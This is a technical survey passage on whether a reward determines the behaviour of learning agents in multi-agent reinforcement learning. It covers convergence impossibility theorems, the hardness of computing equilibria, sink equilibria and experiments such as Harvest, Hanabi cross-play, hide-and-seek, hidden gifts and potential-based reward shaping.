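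Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond fictitious play. They studied uncoupled learning rules, in which an agent's updates depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Agents that each learn independently from their own reward follow rules of this kind. An uncoupled agent must react the same way in any two games that give it the same payoffs, even if the other agents' payoffs differ and the reaction is right for only one of the games. Hart and Mas-Colell used this to show that no rule in a broad class of smooth, deterministic uncoupled rules reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. They later extended the result to simple uncoupled rules that use only the last round of play. With three or more agents, no such rule always finds an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, even in games that have one.

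These proofs show only that each rule fails in at least one game, and typical games may be easier. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions and at least one equilibrium does not involve randomising. It proves that in all but a small fraction of these games, agents can get from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every such equilibrium through a series of best responses. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, provided that each has few actions compared with the number of agents. Where such paths exist, agents are certain to settle eventually if each best-responds with some probability in every round and otherwise repeats its last action. The two drivers who kept switching roads together would also settle under this rule, because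 sooner or later only one of them would move.

This result is encouraging about convergence, but if a game has several such equilibria, agents that don't start at one could end up at any of them. Johnston and colleagues also do not establish how long convergence takes. The games that designers build may not be typical of the games counted. For example, potential games are a vanishingly small share of the count, but designers create one whenever they give a whole team the same reward.

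### The impossibility theorem

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They allow any continuous, deterministic rule that takes the current joint policy to the next one, including rules that use every agent's payoffs. Their proof uses a game published by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in 1986, with these payoffs for agents 1 and 2:

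| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Agent 1: B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If either agent chooses B, the other gets 0 whatever it does. Because of ties like this, the equilibria form a six-sided loop instead of a few separate points. The set of all joint policies has no hole, so no learning rule can draw every joint policy steadily onto the loop. That would in effect shrink a solid region onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible.

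The theorem uses a strict notion of convergence. A joint policy is chain recurrent if the rule can bring it back to where it started with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way, such as rounding errors. Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule makes the chain recurrent policies of this game exactly its Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, place this among three requirements of increasing strength:

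- Nash convergence means that the joint policy approaches some Nash equilibrium from every start.
- Uniform Nash convergence adds a measure of progress, called a Lyapunov function, that falls at every step until the agents reach an equilibrium.
- Global Nash convergence also requires the rule to stay put at every equilibrium, and the Lyapunov function to be the same at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

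The theorem rules out only global Nash convergence. A designer could pick one equilibrium and move every joint policy straight towards it, which satisfies uniform Nash convergence even in Kohlberg and Mertens's game. The abstract of the 2022 paper therefore overstates the result when it says that some starting points cannot end up at a Nash equilibrium under any dynamics. If the agents must also stop at every equilibrium they reach, small nudges can carry them around the loop and back to a point they had already left, so the straight-line rule fails the strictest requirement.

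The game is also degenerate, which for two agents means some policy mixing $k$ actions has more than $k$ best responses. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes the ties that make the game degenerate. Milionis and colleagues show that the straight-line rule, slowed so that it stops at every equilibrium, satisfies their strict notion of convergence in every nondegenerate game.

They also prove a version for approximate equilibria that does not depend on exact ties, since it still holds when all 18 payoffs change slightly. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it covers joint policies from which no agent could gain more than some $\epsilon$, for values of $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09. But the theorem requires the chain recurrent policies to be exactly the approximate equilibria. In most of these altered games, a rule can still bring the agents to an exact equilibrium from every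 start, which would satisfy a designer who only wanted them to end up somewhere nearly stable.

Random rules and rules with memory fall outside both theorems. Hart and Mas-Colell had already found a random uncoupled rule that reaches approximate equilibria. Reinforcement learning usually trains on randomly sampled experience, so the theorems do not directly apply to it. They are best read as limits on what the equilibrium concept can describe, and they provide little evidence about how often trained agents will fail to settle.

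### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The straight-line rule is unrealistic because someone has to know the equilibrium before the agents start moving. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two agents. PPAD is the class of problems that one can efficiently convert into finding a Nash equilibrium, so an efficient method for finding equilibria would solve them all. Nobody has found one, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The difficulty also applies to learning, because if agents reliably reached equilibrium quickly, a designer could simulate them to find equilibria efficiently. These limits concern the worst case as games grow. Small games are often easy to solve, and two-player zero-sum games have efficient methods at any size.

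Agents might still reach an equilibrium slowly, through a huge number of steps that are each easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues ask whether any rule could do this in all games, including nondegenerate ones. They show that certain kinds of rule would have consequences that most computer scientists consider unlikely, but they do not prove that no rule could do it.

| If every step were efficient to compute for | Then |
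|---|---|
| A rule that heads straight for one equilibrium | P = PPAD |
| A rule they construct that sends different regions towards different equilibria | NP = RP |
| Any uniformly convergent rule, and its Lyapunov function too | PPAD = CLS |

P contains the problems that computers can solve efficiently, and RP contains those they can solve efficiently using random choices. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and CLS contains the PPAD problems that repeated local improvement can also solve.

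The first result has a short proof. One step of the straight-line rule gives a direction, and the equilibrium must lie on the line in that direction. Biggar and colleagues prove that one can search a line for equilibria efficiently, so one step would be enough to find the equilibrium. The last result is the most general, because it covers rules that nobody has thought of yet. In a potential game, the potential is an easily computed measure of progress, but the result suggests that games in general have no such measure.

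A rule could still converge without having an efficient Lyapunov function. The paper conjectures that even the existence of such a rule would imply P = PPAD, but gives reasons to think that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, cannot prove the conjecture.

### What average play can predict

A designer can avoid many of these difficulties by predicting only the average of play. If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of the joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

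$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \geq \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})].$$

In other words, no agent would do better by committing to a single action in advance while the others carried on as before. Average regret measures how far the recorded play is from meeting this condition.

Many different outcomes meet the condition. In the stag hunt, the hunters could hunt stag together in any share of rounds, from none to all, and hunt hare together in the rest. They could also make different choices from each other in up to 37.5% of rounds. In the version of Shapley's game, the Nash equilibrium and an even spread over the six joint actions of the cycle both meet the condition, although the average payoff is 0 at the equilibrium and 0.5 over the cycle.

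Coarse correlated equilibria can include strictly dominated actions. Suppose agent 1 in that game also had an inferior copy of action 1 that always gave it 0.1 less reward. If it used the copy in place of action 1 throughout the cycle, it would average about 0.47. Any fixed action would average at most 0, so the condition would still hold. Garrido-Merchán points out that people often credit no-regret learners with reaching correlated equilibria, a smaller set in which an agent could not gain by replacing one of its actions with another whenever it was about to use it. That stricter condition would rule out the inferior copy. Some no-regret learning rules would also stop using the copy, but a designer who knows only that regret vanishes cannot assume they will.

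The prediction also leaves out what happens from one round to the next. Milionis and colleagues note that averages can converge even when play is periodic or chaotic. A warehouse operator who needs to know whether two robots will block each other tomorrow learns little from their average behavior over a million rounds, although that average may be enough to bound the total cost.

### Predicting where learning leads

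Papadimitriou and Piliouras have argued for a different response, which is to treat the long-run behaviour of learning agents as the outcome of the game, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The prediction then needs a learning rule. Most of this work uses the replicator dynamic, in which an action becomes more common when it earns more than the agent's current average:

$$\dot{x}_{i,s} = x_{i,s}\big(u_i(s, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big).$$

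Here $x_{i,s}$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $s$, and the dot means its rate of change.

A preference graph roughly maps this process. Each node is a joint action, and an arrow leads from one node to another if a single agent can make that change without lowering its own reward. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. The stag hunt has two sink equilibria of one node each, and the version of Shapley's game has one, which contains the six joint actions in its cycle. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a computer can find them all in time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table.

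Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, estimate how often agents reach each sink. If the agents start near a definite joint action, the method treats learning as a random walk along the arrows, where the probability of each move is proportional to how much the moving agent gains. The probability $h_{vS}$ of reaching sink $S$ from a node $v$ outside the sinks then satisfies

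$$h_{vS} = \sum_w p_{vw} h_{wS},$$

where $p_{vw}$ is the probability of moving from $v$ to $w$. If one hunter is after a stag and the other a hare, the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1. The pair therefore ends up hunting hare with probability 3/4 and stag with probability 1/4. Moves that leave the agent's payoff unchanged need separate treatment, because learners drift along them far more slowly. The paper includes an example in which such a move lets agents drift away from a Nash equilibrium for good, so that equilibrium is not part of any sink.

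If the agents may start with any mixture of actions, Hakim and colleagues draw many starting joint policies at random, run a noisy version of the replicator dynamic from each, and count how many runs end at each outcome. For the stag hunt without noise, the share of starts that lead to each outcome can be calculated exactly. When all starting probabilities are equally likely, about 16% of starts lead to stag and 84% to hare. If both hunters start with a 50% chance of each action, they always end up hunting hare. To predict the outcome, a designer therefore has to know where training starts as well as how the agents learn.

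Hakim and colleagues tested randomly generated games and got stable estimates for fairly large ones on a laptop. They stopped sampling when the running estimate was within 1% of the final one, so more sampling would not have changed the result much. The estimates may not hold for other kinds of learning agent, which could reach the sinks more or less often.

Sinks also don't always match the attractors of the replicator dynamic one to one. An attractor is a minimal set of joint policies that draws in everything starting close enough to it. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, and conjectured that each contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disprove the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, using games that have two sinks but only one attractor.

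The counterexamples work because an arrow changes one agent's action at a time, while learners change their probabilities together. In the three-agent example, part of the game gives each agent two actions. No path of arrows leads from joint action $a$, which belongs to one sink, to joint action $b$, which belongs to the other. But if all three agents shift away from $a$ at the same rate, the probability $w$ that each gives to its action in $b$ follows

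$$\dot{w} = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2.$$

This is never negative, so $w$ rises from near 0 towards 1/2. It stops there, but a small push is enough to send it on towards 1 and the other sink. An attractor that contains one sink must therefore contain both.

For two-agent games, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a condition, called pseudoconvexity, under which a sink does correspond to an attractor. The condition applies to every set of four joint actions, formed from two actions for each agent, in which exactly three belong to the sink. One of those three differs from the fourth in both agents' actions. The gains each agent would get by switching alone from that joint action to its other action must add up to zero or less. A computer can check this quickly, and the condition holds for all two-agent zero-sum games.

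In their 2026 paper on limit cycles, Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic, with any number of agents and payoffs of any size. For Shapley's game and Jordan's, a designer can therefore predict stable cycling from the order of each agent's preferences alone. Whether other cycles are stable depends on the payoffs. They also give an efficient test of whether a proposed cycle is stable, though a designer still has to find the cycle first. Finally, they prove that a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under a continuous version of fictitious play. This makes the prediction less dependent on the choice of learning rule, but both rules are much simpler than training a neural network.

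An attractor can also be too broad a prediction. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game in which one agent has a dominated action that dies out from every start where all actions are in use. The game's only attractor is still the set of all joint policies, because an attractor must also cover starts where the agent never uses the better action.

All these methods need a payoff for every joint action. In a Markov game, the designer would have to replace actions with whole policies. With only ten states and two actions, each agent has 1,024 deterministic policies, so a preference graph for two agents has more than a million nodes. Compact descriptions of a game do not generally solve the problem. Hakim and colleagues note that finding sinks from some of them is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. For systems of realistic size, a designer may have to train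 the agents several times and see what they end up doing.

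## Experiments in which one reward produced different behaviour

Researchers can test how much a reward determines agents' behaviour by holding it fixed and changing something else, such as the learning algorithm, the partner, the length of training or what the agents observe. In several such experiments, the same reward led to quite different behaviour.

### Harvest: changing the learning algorithm

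In Harvest, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples regrow faster where other apples are nearby, and a patch does not regrow once agents have picked all its apples. Agents can also tag one another. A tagged agent leaves the game for a short time, and the tagger earns nothing for it.

Suppose leaving an apple on the ground leads to two more apples later, and five agents are equally likely to pick each of the three. An agent that leaves the apple gets 0.6 apples on average, while an agent that picks it immediately gets 1. The group would get three apples instead of one if everyone waited, so this is a social dilemma. But agents play many steps together and can react to each other, so the reward does not rule out restraint.

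Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward from each action and learns from stored experience. The agents first harvested inefficiently, then depleted the apples and fought, and eventually learned to harvest more sustainably.

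Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced this sequence with DQN. They then gave the same reward to agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, using only recent experience. These agents overharvested and never recovered, even with longer training or different algorithm settings.

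The DQN result comes from a single run, although it agrees with the 2017 experiments. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents get stuck because, once the apples are gone, all their recent experience comes from a depleted grid, whereas DQN agents store old experience and can still learn from what happened before the collapse. This is plausible, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation by giving PPO a store of old experience.

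### A reward learned from whole episodes

The same paper proposes a way to get PPO agents out of the collapse, called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP). The designer chooses a score for a whole episode and leaves a neural network to work out what each agent should earn at each step. The paper uses four scores from the 2017 study:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples the group collects per step |
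| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of the agents' totals |
| Sustainability | How late in the episode, on average, agents collect apples |
| Peace | The share of the agents' time not spent out of the game after being tagged |

These scores are also imperfect statements of a goal. With five agents, the equality score is 0.2 even when one agent takes every apple. Agents could get a high sustainability score by picking very few apples if they picked them late.

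Training repeats three steps. First, the agents play an episode, and the system stores it with its score. Next, a shared reward model $\hat{r}(o,a)$ gives each agent a reward for every action $a$ that it took after observing $o$, and PPO updates each agent separately to earn more of this predicted reward. The system also updates the reward model at regular intervals, using pairs of stored episodes. It adds up the predicted rewards in episodes $x$ and $y$ to get $s_x$ and $s_y$, and converts them into a probability that $x$ has the higher score:

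$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}.$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 12 for $x$ and 10 for $y$, the model gives $x$ an 88% chance of being the better episode. If $y$ scored higher, training lowers the predicted rewards for what agents did in $x$ and raises those for what they did in $y$. Pairs with a large difference in score count for more. Over many comparisons, an action that is common in bad episodes and rare in good ones should end up with a low predicted reward.

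In the joint version of MARP, each sum covers all the agents in an episode. The local version compares one agent's record from each episode but still labels that record by the group's score, so an agent that held back while the others stripped the grid gets the same poor label as they do.

When the score was efficiency, the agents in both versions recovered from the collapse and reached stable cooperation, and neither version was consistently better over five runs. In the joint version, the model learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. The model in the local version did not learn this difference, but its agents also recovered, so a lower reward for isolated apples cannot fully explain the recovery.

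Under the local version, equality fell steadily when efficiency was the only score. When the researchers used efficiency multiplied by equality instead, the collapse first got worse, but the agents eventually kept equality high. The paper reports that adding a second score improved that score in every combination without reducing efficiency.

MARP changes the reward, so its success does not show whether the original reward could have produced cooperation under PPO. It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the new reward, because MARP stores up to 5,000 past episodes for training the reward model. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that these may preserve information from before the collapse, which ordinary PPO discards. The experiments cover one game with similar agents, and they use an exact formula as the judge, which is more consistent than human judges would be.

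### Changing the training run and the partner

Two runs of the same algorithm can also produce different agents. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner can treat a team with a shared reward as a single agent choosing joint actions, but that this loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. Agents that train together settle on one between themselves. Researchers can check whether separate runs settled on the same one by using cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs.

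*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two agents each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together should settle on one of the nine and earn 1. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, agents from separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if every run chose the tenth lever.

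The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. A pair can therefore invent a code, such as using a hint about red to mean "play your newest card". Agents trained with a strong existing method scored about 24 with their training partners, but only about 2.5 in cross-play. A designer would have seen almost no difference between the runs from the training scores alone.

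The proposed remedy, other-play, changes the training partner but keeps the game's reward the same. During training, it randomly relabels features that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the five colours in Hanabi, so a code that depends on red stops working. In the lever game, an agent that picks one of the nine equal levers matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pick the tenth. In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score to about 15, and to about 22 when agents also had to predict facts about their own cards. The designer has to know which features are interchangeable, and the method cannot choose between conventions that relabelling cannot turn into one another.

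Agents can get low cross-play scores without having learned incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) found that agents in the cooking game Overcooked often failed with new partners because those partners led them into situations they had never met in training. When the researchers mixed such situations into training, independently trained agents coordinated successfully. So a designer should check whether the agents can cope with unfamiliar states before concluding that a game has several equilibria that matter in practice.

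### Predicting from a reward inferred from behaviour

A designer who does not know what reward some agents are pursuing can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer it from their behaviour. The designer could then use the inferred reward to predict how the agents would treat a new partner. The main difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) note that a single Nash equilibrium can fit many reward structures, including ones that change what kind of game it is.

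Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. The researchers observed an equilibrium in which driver 1 swerved and driver 2 went straight. They then inferred each driver's reward while holding the other driver's behaviour fixed. The table shows driver 1's rewards.

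| Driver 1's action | True reward if driver 2 goes straight | True reward if driver 2 swerves | Inferred reward in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Go straight | −10 | 1 | −0.245 |

The inferred reward explains the observed behaviour perfectly, because it predicts that driver 1 will swerve. If a new driver 2 always swerves, driver 1 should go straight, but the inferred reward still predicts a swerve. The observations contained no information about what driver 1 would gain when driver 2 swerves.

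Fu and colleagues then tested inferred rewards in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from an auction, lowered the average value the other three placed on the item, and let the bidder pursue the inferred reward against them. The table gives the bidder's average payoff.

| How the bidder chooses its bids | Original opponents | New opponents |
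|---|---|---|
| From its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| By copying its old strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| From a reward inferred with a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| From a reward with only its average valuation inferred | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The last method worked because the researchers built in the rules of the auction and had to infer only one number. The neural network could learn a reward that fit the old auction but meant little elsewhere. The evidence is weak for the paper's claim that copying and the neural network both did worse against new opponents. Copying earned 81% of the best payoff in the original auction and 83% in the new one. The neural network's share fell from 87% to 79%, a small change given how much results varied between runs.

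A designer can also gain information by observing the same agent with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each of $n$ agents in a group has its own interests $r_i$ and a level of altruism $\lambda_i$, and that it acts on

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is selfish, a positive value makes it care about the others' rewards, and a negative value makes it want to reduce them. An observer who sees the agent in only one group may be unable to tell whether it blocks a doorway because it likes standing there or because it wants to annoy its partner. If it stops blocking the doorway when it has a different partner, the second explanation becomes more likely.

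The paper proves that observers can recover each agent's altruism level exactly, and its own interests up to a constant, if they see the agent in two groups that behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the agents are at a quantal response equilibrium, where they favour better actions but still explore. For a given reward, this equilibrium is only guaranteed to be unique if agents explore enough, as the stag hunt shows, but the paper and the abstract of Freihaut and Ramponi both treat it as always unique. This may not affect the inference, which starts from the equilibrium that the observers saw, but it does affect prediction, because even the correct reward could leave several possible outcomes with a new partner.

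To test the method, the researchers simulated three chefs who worked in pairs in a small version of Overcooked. The chefs differed in whether they earned reward for cooking, delivering or both, and all were selfish or slightly hostile to each other. After inferring the chefs' rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they set to values between −8 and 8. They compared the remaining chef's payoff with what it would have earned beside a partner that knew the true rewards. With data from all three pairs, the average error was 0.025, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single pair, it was 0.330.

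An existing method that also saw only one pair had an error of 0.450. When the researchers made the AI partner more altruistic under this method, the chef's payoff did not improve and sometimes fell, because the partner was trying to help with goals the chef did not have. This is more worrying than a slightly inaccurate prediction, because a designer who set the altruism level would expect a helpful agent.

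All the demonstrations came from simulated agents whose rewards had the form the method assumes, in environments small enough to solve without neural networks. The method has not been tested on people, or on agents whose altruism depends on whom they are with. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from recordings of animals foraging together. They make a more modest claim, since they look only for a reward that is compatible with the behaviour, not necessarily the true one.

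### Hide-and-seek: changing the length of training

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earn 1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earn the opposite. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can lock objects in place, and only their own team can unlock them. The reward stayed the same throughout training, but the teams went through six stages of behaviour.

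| Stage | New behaviour | What an analyst would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | The reward |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | Boxes block sight, and agents can move and lock them |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | Ramps are high enough to get over the walls |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps or take them inside | Hiders can reach the ramps before the seekers can move |
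| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | An agent can propel itself while standing on a box |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move | The same fact as in stage 5 |

An analyst could reasonably have foreseen the first four stages by asking how each team would best respond to the other's latest strategy. A causal diagram would also have helped, because it would show that both teams' actions affect whether the seekers can see the hiders by changing the positions of boxes and ramps. The ride on the box was harder to foresee because it relied on the simulator applying an agent's movement force even when the agent was not touching the floor, which the researchers had not intended anyone to use. Nobody could have predicted it from the reward, though someone who studied the movement code closely might have spotted it.

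An analyst with a correct list of strategies still would not have known when each one would appear. In one standard configuration, the teams needed about 132 million episodes to reach the fourth stage. If a designer had stopped training at stage 2, the hiders' shelters would have looked like a successful final strategy, although a seeker that could use a ramp would have defeated them.

The game is zero-sum between the teams, so the minimax theorem applies if each team acts as one player. But the theorem describes optimal play, which training may never reach. In each of the first five stages, one team could have done better by changing its strategy, so none of them was an equilibrium. The sixth may not have been one either, since nobody has shown that the seekers had no better strategy.

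### Hidden gifts: a reward that agents fail to exploit

In the opposite case, an analyst can easily see what agents should do but training does not find it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a four-by-four grid with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns a reward $r$ for opening its own door, and a further $2r$ if both doors are open. To earn the further reward, the agent that finds the key first has to open its door and then drop the key for the other. The researchers call this a hidden gift because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether anyone has left it there.

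The agents' interests do not conflict. An agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it. If the other agent then opens the second door, the first agent's total reward rises from $r$ to $3r$. An analyst who reasoned about the payoffs would predict that the agents succeed.

The researchers trained agents with nine algorithms, including several designed for teams, using ten random seeds for each. After training, the agents succeeded jointly less often than agents that acted at random, whichever algorithm was used. Random agents sometimes drop the key by accident. The trained agents mostly kept the key after opening their own door or, under several of the team algorithms, held or avoided it without reliably opening any door. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

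When each agent could also observe its own last action, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method now succeeded much more often than random agents, though their success varied widely over time and between runs. With this information, a network with memory could connect the shared reward to having dropped the key earlier. The other algorithms that the researchers tried with this information, including PPO, still failed. Success therefore depended on both the observations and the algorithm, although neither changed the reward.

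The successful agents were also sensitive to the order in which they moved. In the standard version, the same agent always moves first within each time step. When the researchers alternated the order between episodes, joint success fell sharply, and when they chose the order at random, it almost disappeared. They suggest that agents could no longer predict who would reach the key first when both were close to it.

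The task is hard partly because the value of dropping the key depends on whether the other agent has learned to use it, which changes during training. Malenfant and Richards added a term to the learning rule that is meant to correct for this, using only the agent's own policy. Over a longer run of 26,000 episodes, agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the term, but they were much steadier with it. To use the term, the designer must separate the individual reward from the shared one in advance.

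The researchers also changed the reward itself for the policy-gradient agents that could see their last action.

| Reward | Joint success compared with the normal reward |
|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for the first time an agent drops the key after opening its door | Rose faster |
| Penalty for each step an agent keeps the key after opening its door | Agents tended to avoid the key |
| Small random rewards, reduced over time | Much lower |
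| Individual reward only | None |
| Shared reward only | Much lower, but not zero |

The penalty was supposed to make agents drop the key. The paper gives its size as 1 in one place and 0.5 in another, and even the smaller size may explain why the penalty failed. An agent that has not yet learned what to do after opening its door, and picks among its six actions at random, will keep the key for five extra steps on average. At 0.5 per step, it loses 2.5, which is more than it earned for opening the door. Until the agent learns to drop the key, it earns more reward by never picking it up.

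## Changing the reward so that the outcome can be predicted

Malenfant and Richards's penalty for keeping the key also discouraged agents from picking it up. Before changing a reward, a designer needs to know which incentives the change will affect. Some changes provably keep every equilibrium, so they can affect only how agents learn. Others create a different game, ideally one whose outcome is easier to predict.

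### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to change how agents learn or what they learn. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number $\Phi_i(s)$ to each state, and agent $i$ receives an extra reward when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

The potential here is a score that the designer gives to states. It is not the potential of a potential game, although the two share a name and symbol.

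In the key task, for instance, the designer could set $\Phi_i$ to −0.5 while an agent holds the key after opening its door, and to 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the agent would lose 0.5 when it opened the door and get it back when it dropped the key. If it kept the key, it would get the 0.5 back at the end of the episode, because $\Phi_i$ has to be zero in a final state. The agent would therefore lose nothing overall by picking up the key.

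The same cancellation happens along any path through the states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_i(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The term for the final state is zero, and in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the remaining term to zero as long as $\Phi_i$ is bounded. Every joint policy's value for agent $i$ therefore shifts by the same constant, $-\Phi_i(s_0)$. An agent gains exactly as much as before by changing its policy, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

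In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011), Lu, Schwartz and Givigi prove this for Markov games with any mixture of common and conflicting interests. They also prove the converse, that any shaping term without this form changes the equilibria of at least one game. Such a term may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. For example, a small bonus for defecting leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

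The guarantee requires the shaping term and the learning algorithm to use the same discount. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments. With that mismatch, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and an agent also collects 5% of the potential of each state it visits after the first, discounted by how late it arrives. This gives it a reason to stay where the potential is high. Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect negligible in their case.

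### The same equilibria but different behaviour

Potential-based shaping keeps all the equilibria, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011, so it doesn't reduce the set $E$ of outcomes a designer has to consider. It can still affect which outcome the agents reach. In experiments, Devlin and Kudenko found that shaping changed how agents explored and could change the joint policy they settled on.

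An agent that followed the exact gradient of its value would learn as before, since adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, but real agents work from estimates. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Eric Wiewiora that, for a single agent using Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of what each action earns. As in the stag hunt, the starting point can decide which equilibrium agents reach. If two hunters have to walk to their prey, a potential that is higher near the stag will bring them together there more often early in training, and one that is higher near the hares will bring them together at the stag less often.

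*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses shaping to make simulated football teams play in ways that people would find sensible. An image-and-text model compared a picture of the pitch with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics", and the similarity between them served as the potential. A second model chose new instructions as training went on. The paper reports a higher win rate and more sensible play, but it also proves that the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shaping can therefore guide agents towards sensible play, but if the original reward made a strange tactic optimal, that tactic would still be optimal afterwards.

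The order in which a designer introduces reward terms can also affect what agents do. Ritz and colleagues turned a factory's written requirements into rewards for agents that carried items between machines. Agents earned 1 for each finished task. They lost 1 for moving during an emergency signal and smaller amounts for each step, collision or use of the wrong machine. With six agents, using the full reward from the start prevented emergency violations, but the agents did not finish their work within the 50-step limit. When the researchers began with a simpler reward and added the remaining penalties about halfway through training, the agents finished and still committed few violations.

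The paper treats this experiment as an application of potential-based shaping, with matching discounts and a final potential of zero. But the researchers had removed the original reward and used only differences in potential. As described, every policy would earn the same total, so every joint policy would be an equilibrium. The agents learned useful behaviour anyway, probably because they responded to the immediate rewards and did not fully account for the correction at the end, when the potential is set to zero. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the equilibria of the original game, which does not help predict behaviour when that game has no rewards.

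### Rewards that keep the order of outcomes

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) gives a condition that allows much larger changes. With the other agents' policies held fixed, if the new reward ranks every course of events that agent $i$ could bring about in the same order as the old reward, whatever was best for the agent is still best. The paper concludes that the set of Nash equilibria stays the same when the order is preserved for every agent and for all policies of the others.

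The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results. Its proof also seems to depend on the other agents not randomising their actions, although the theorem does not state this. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

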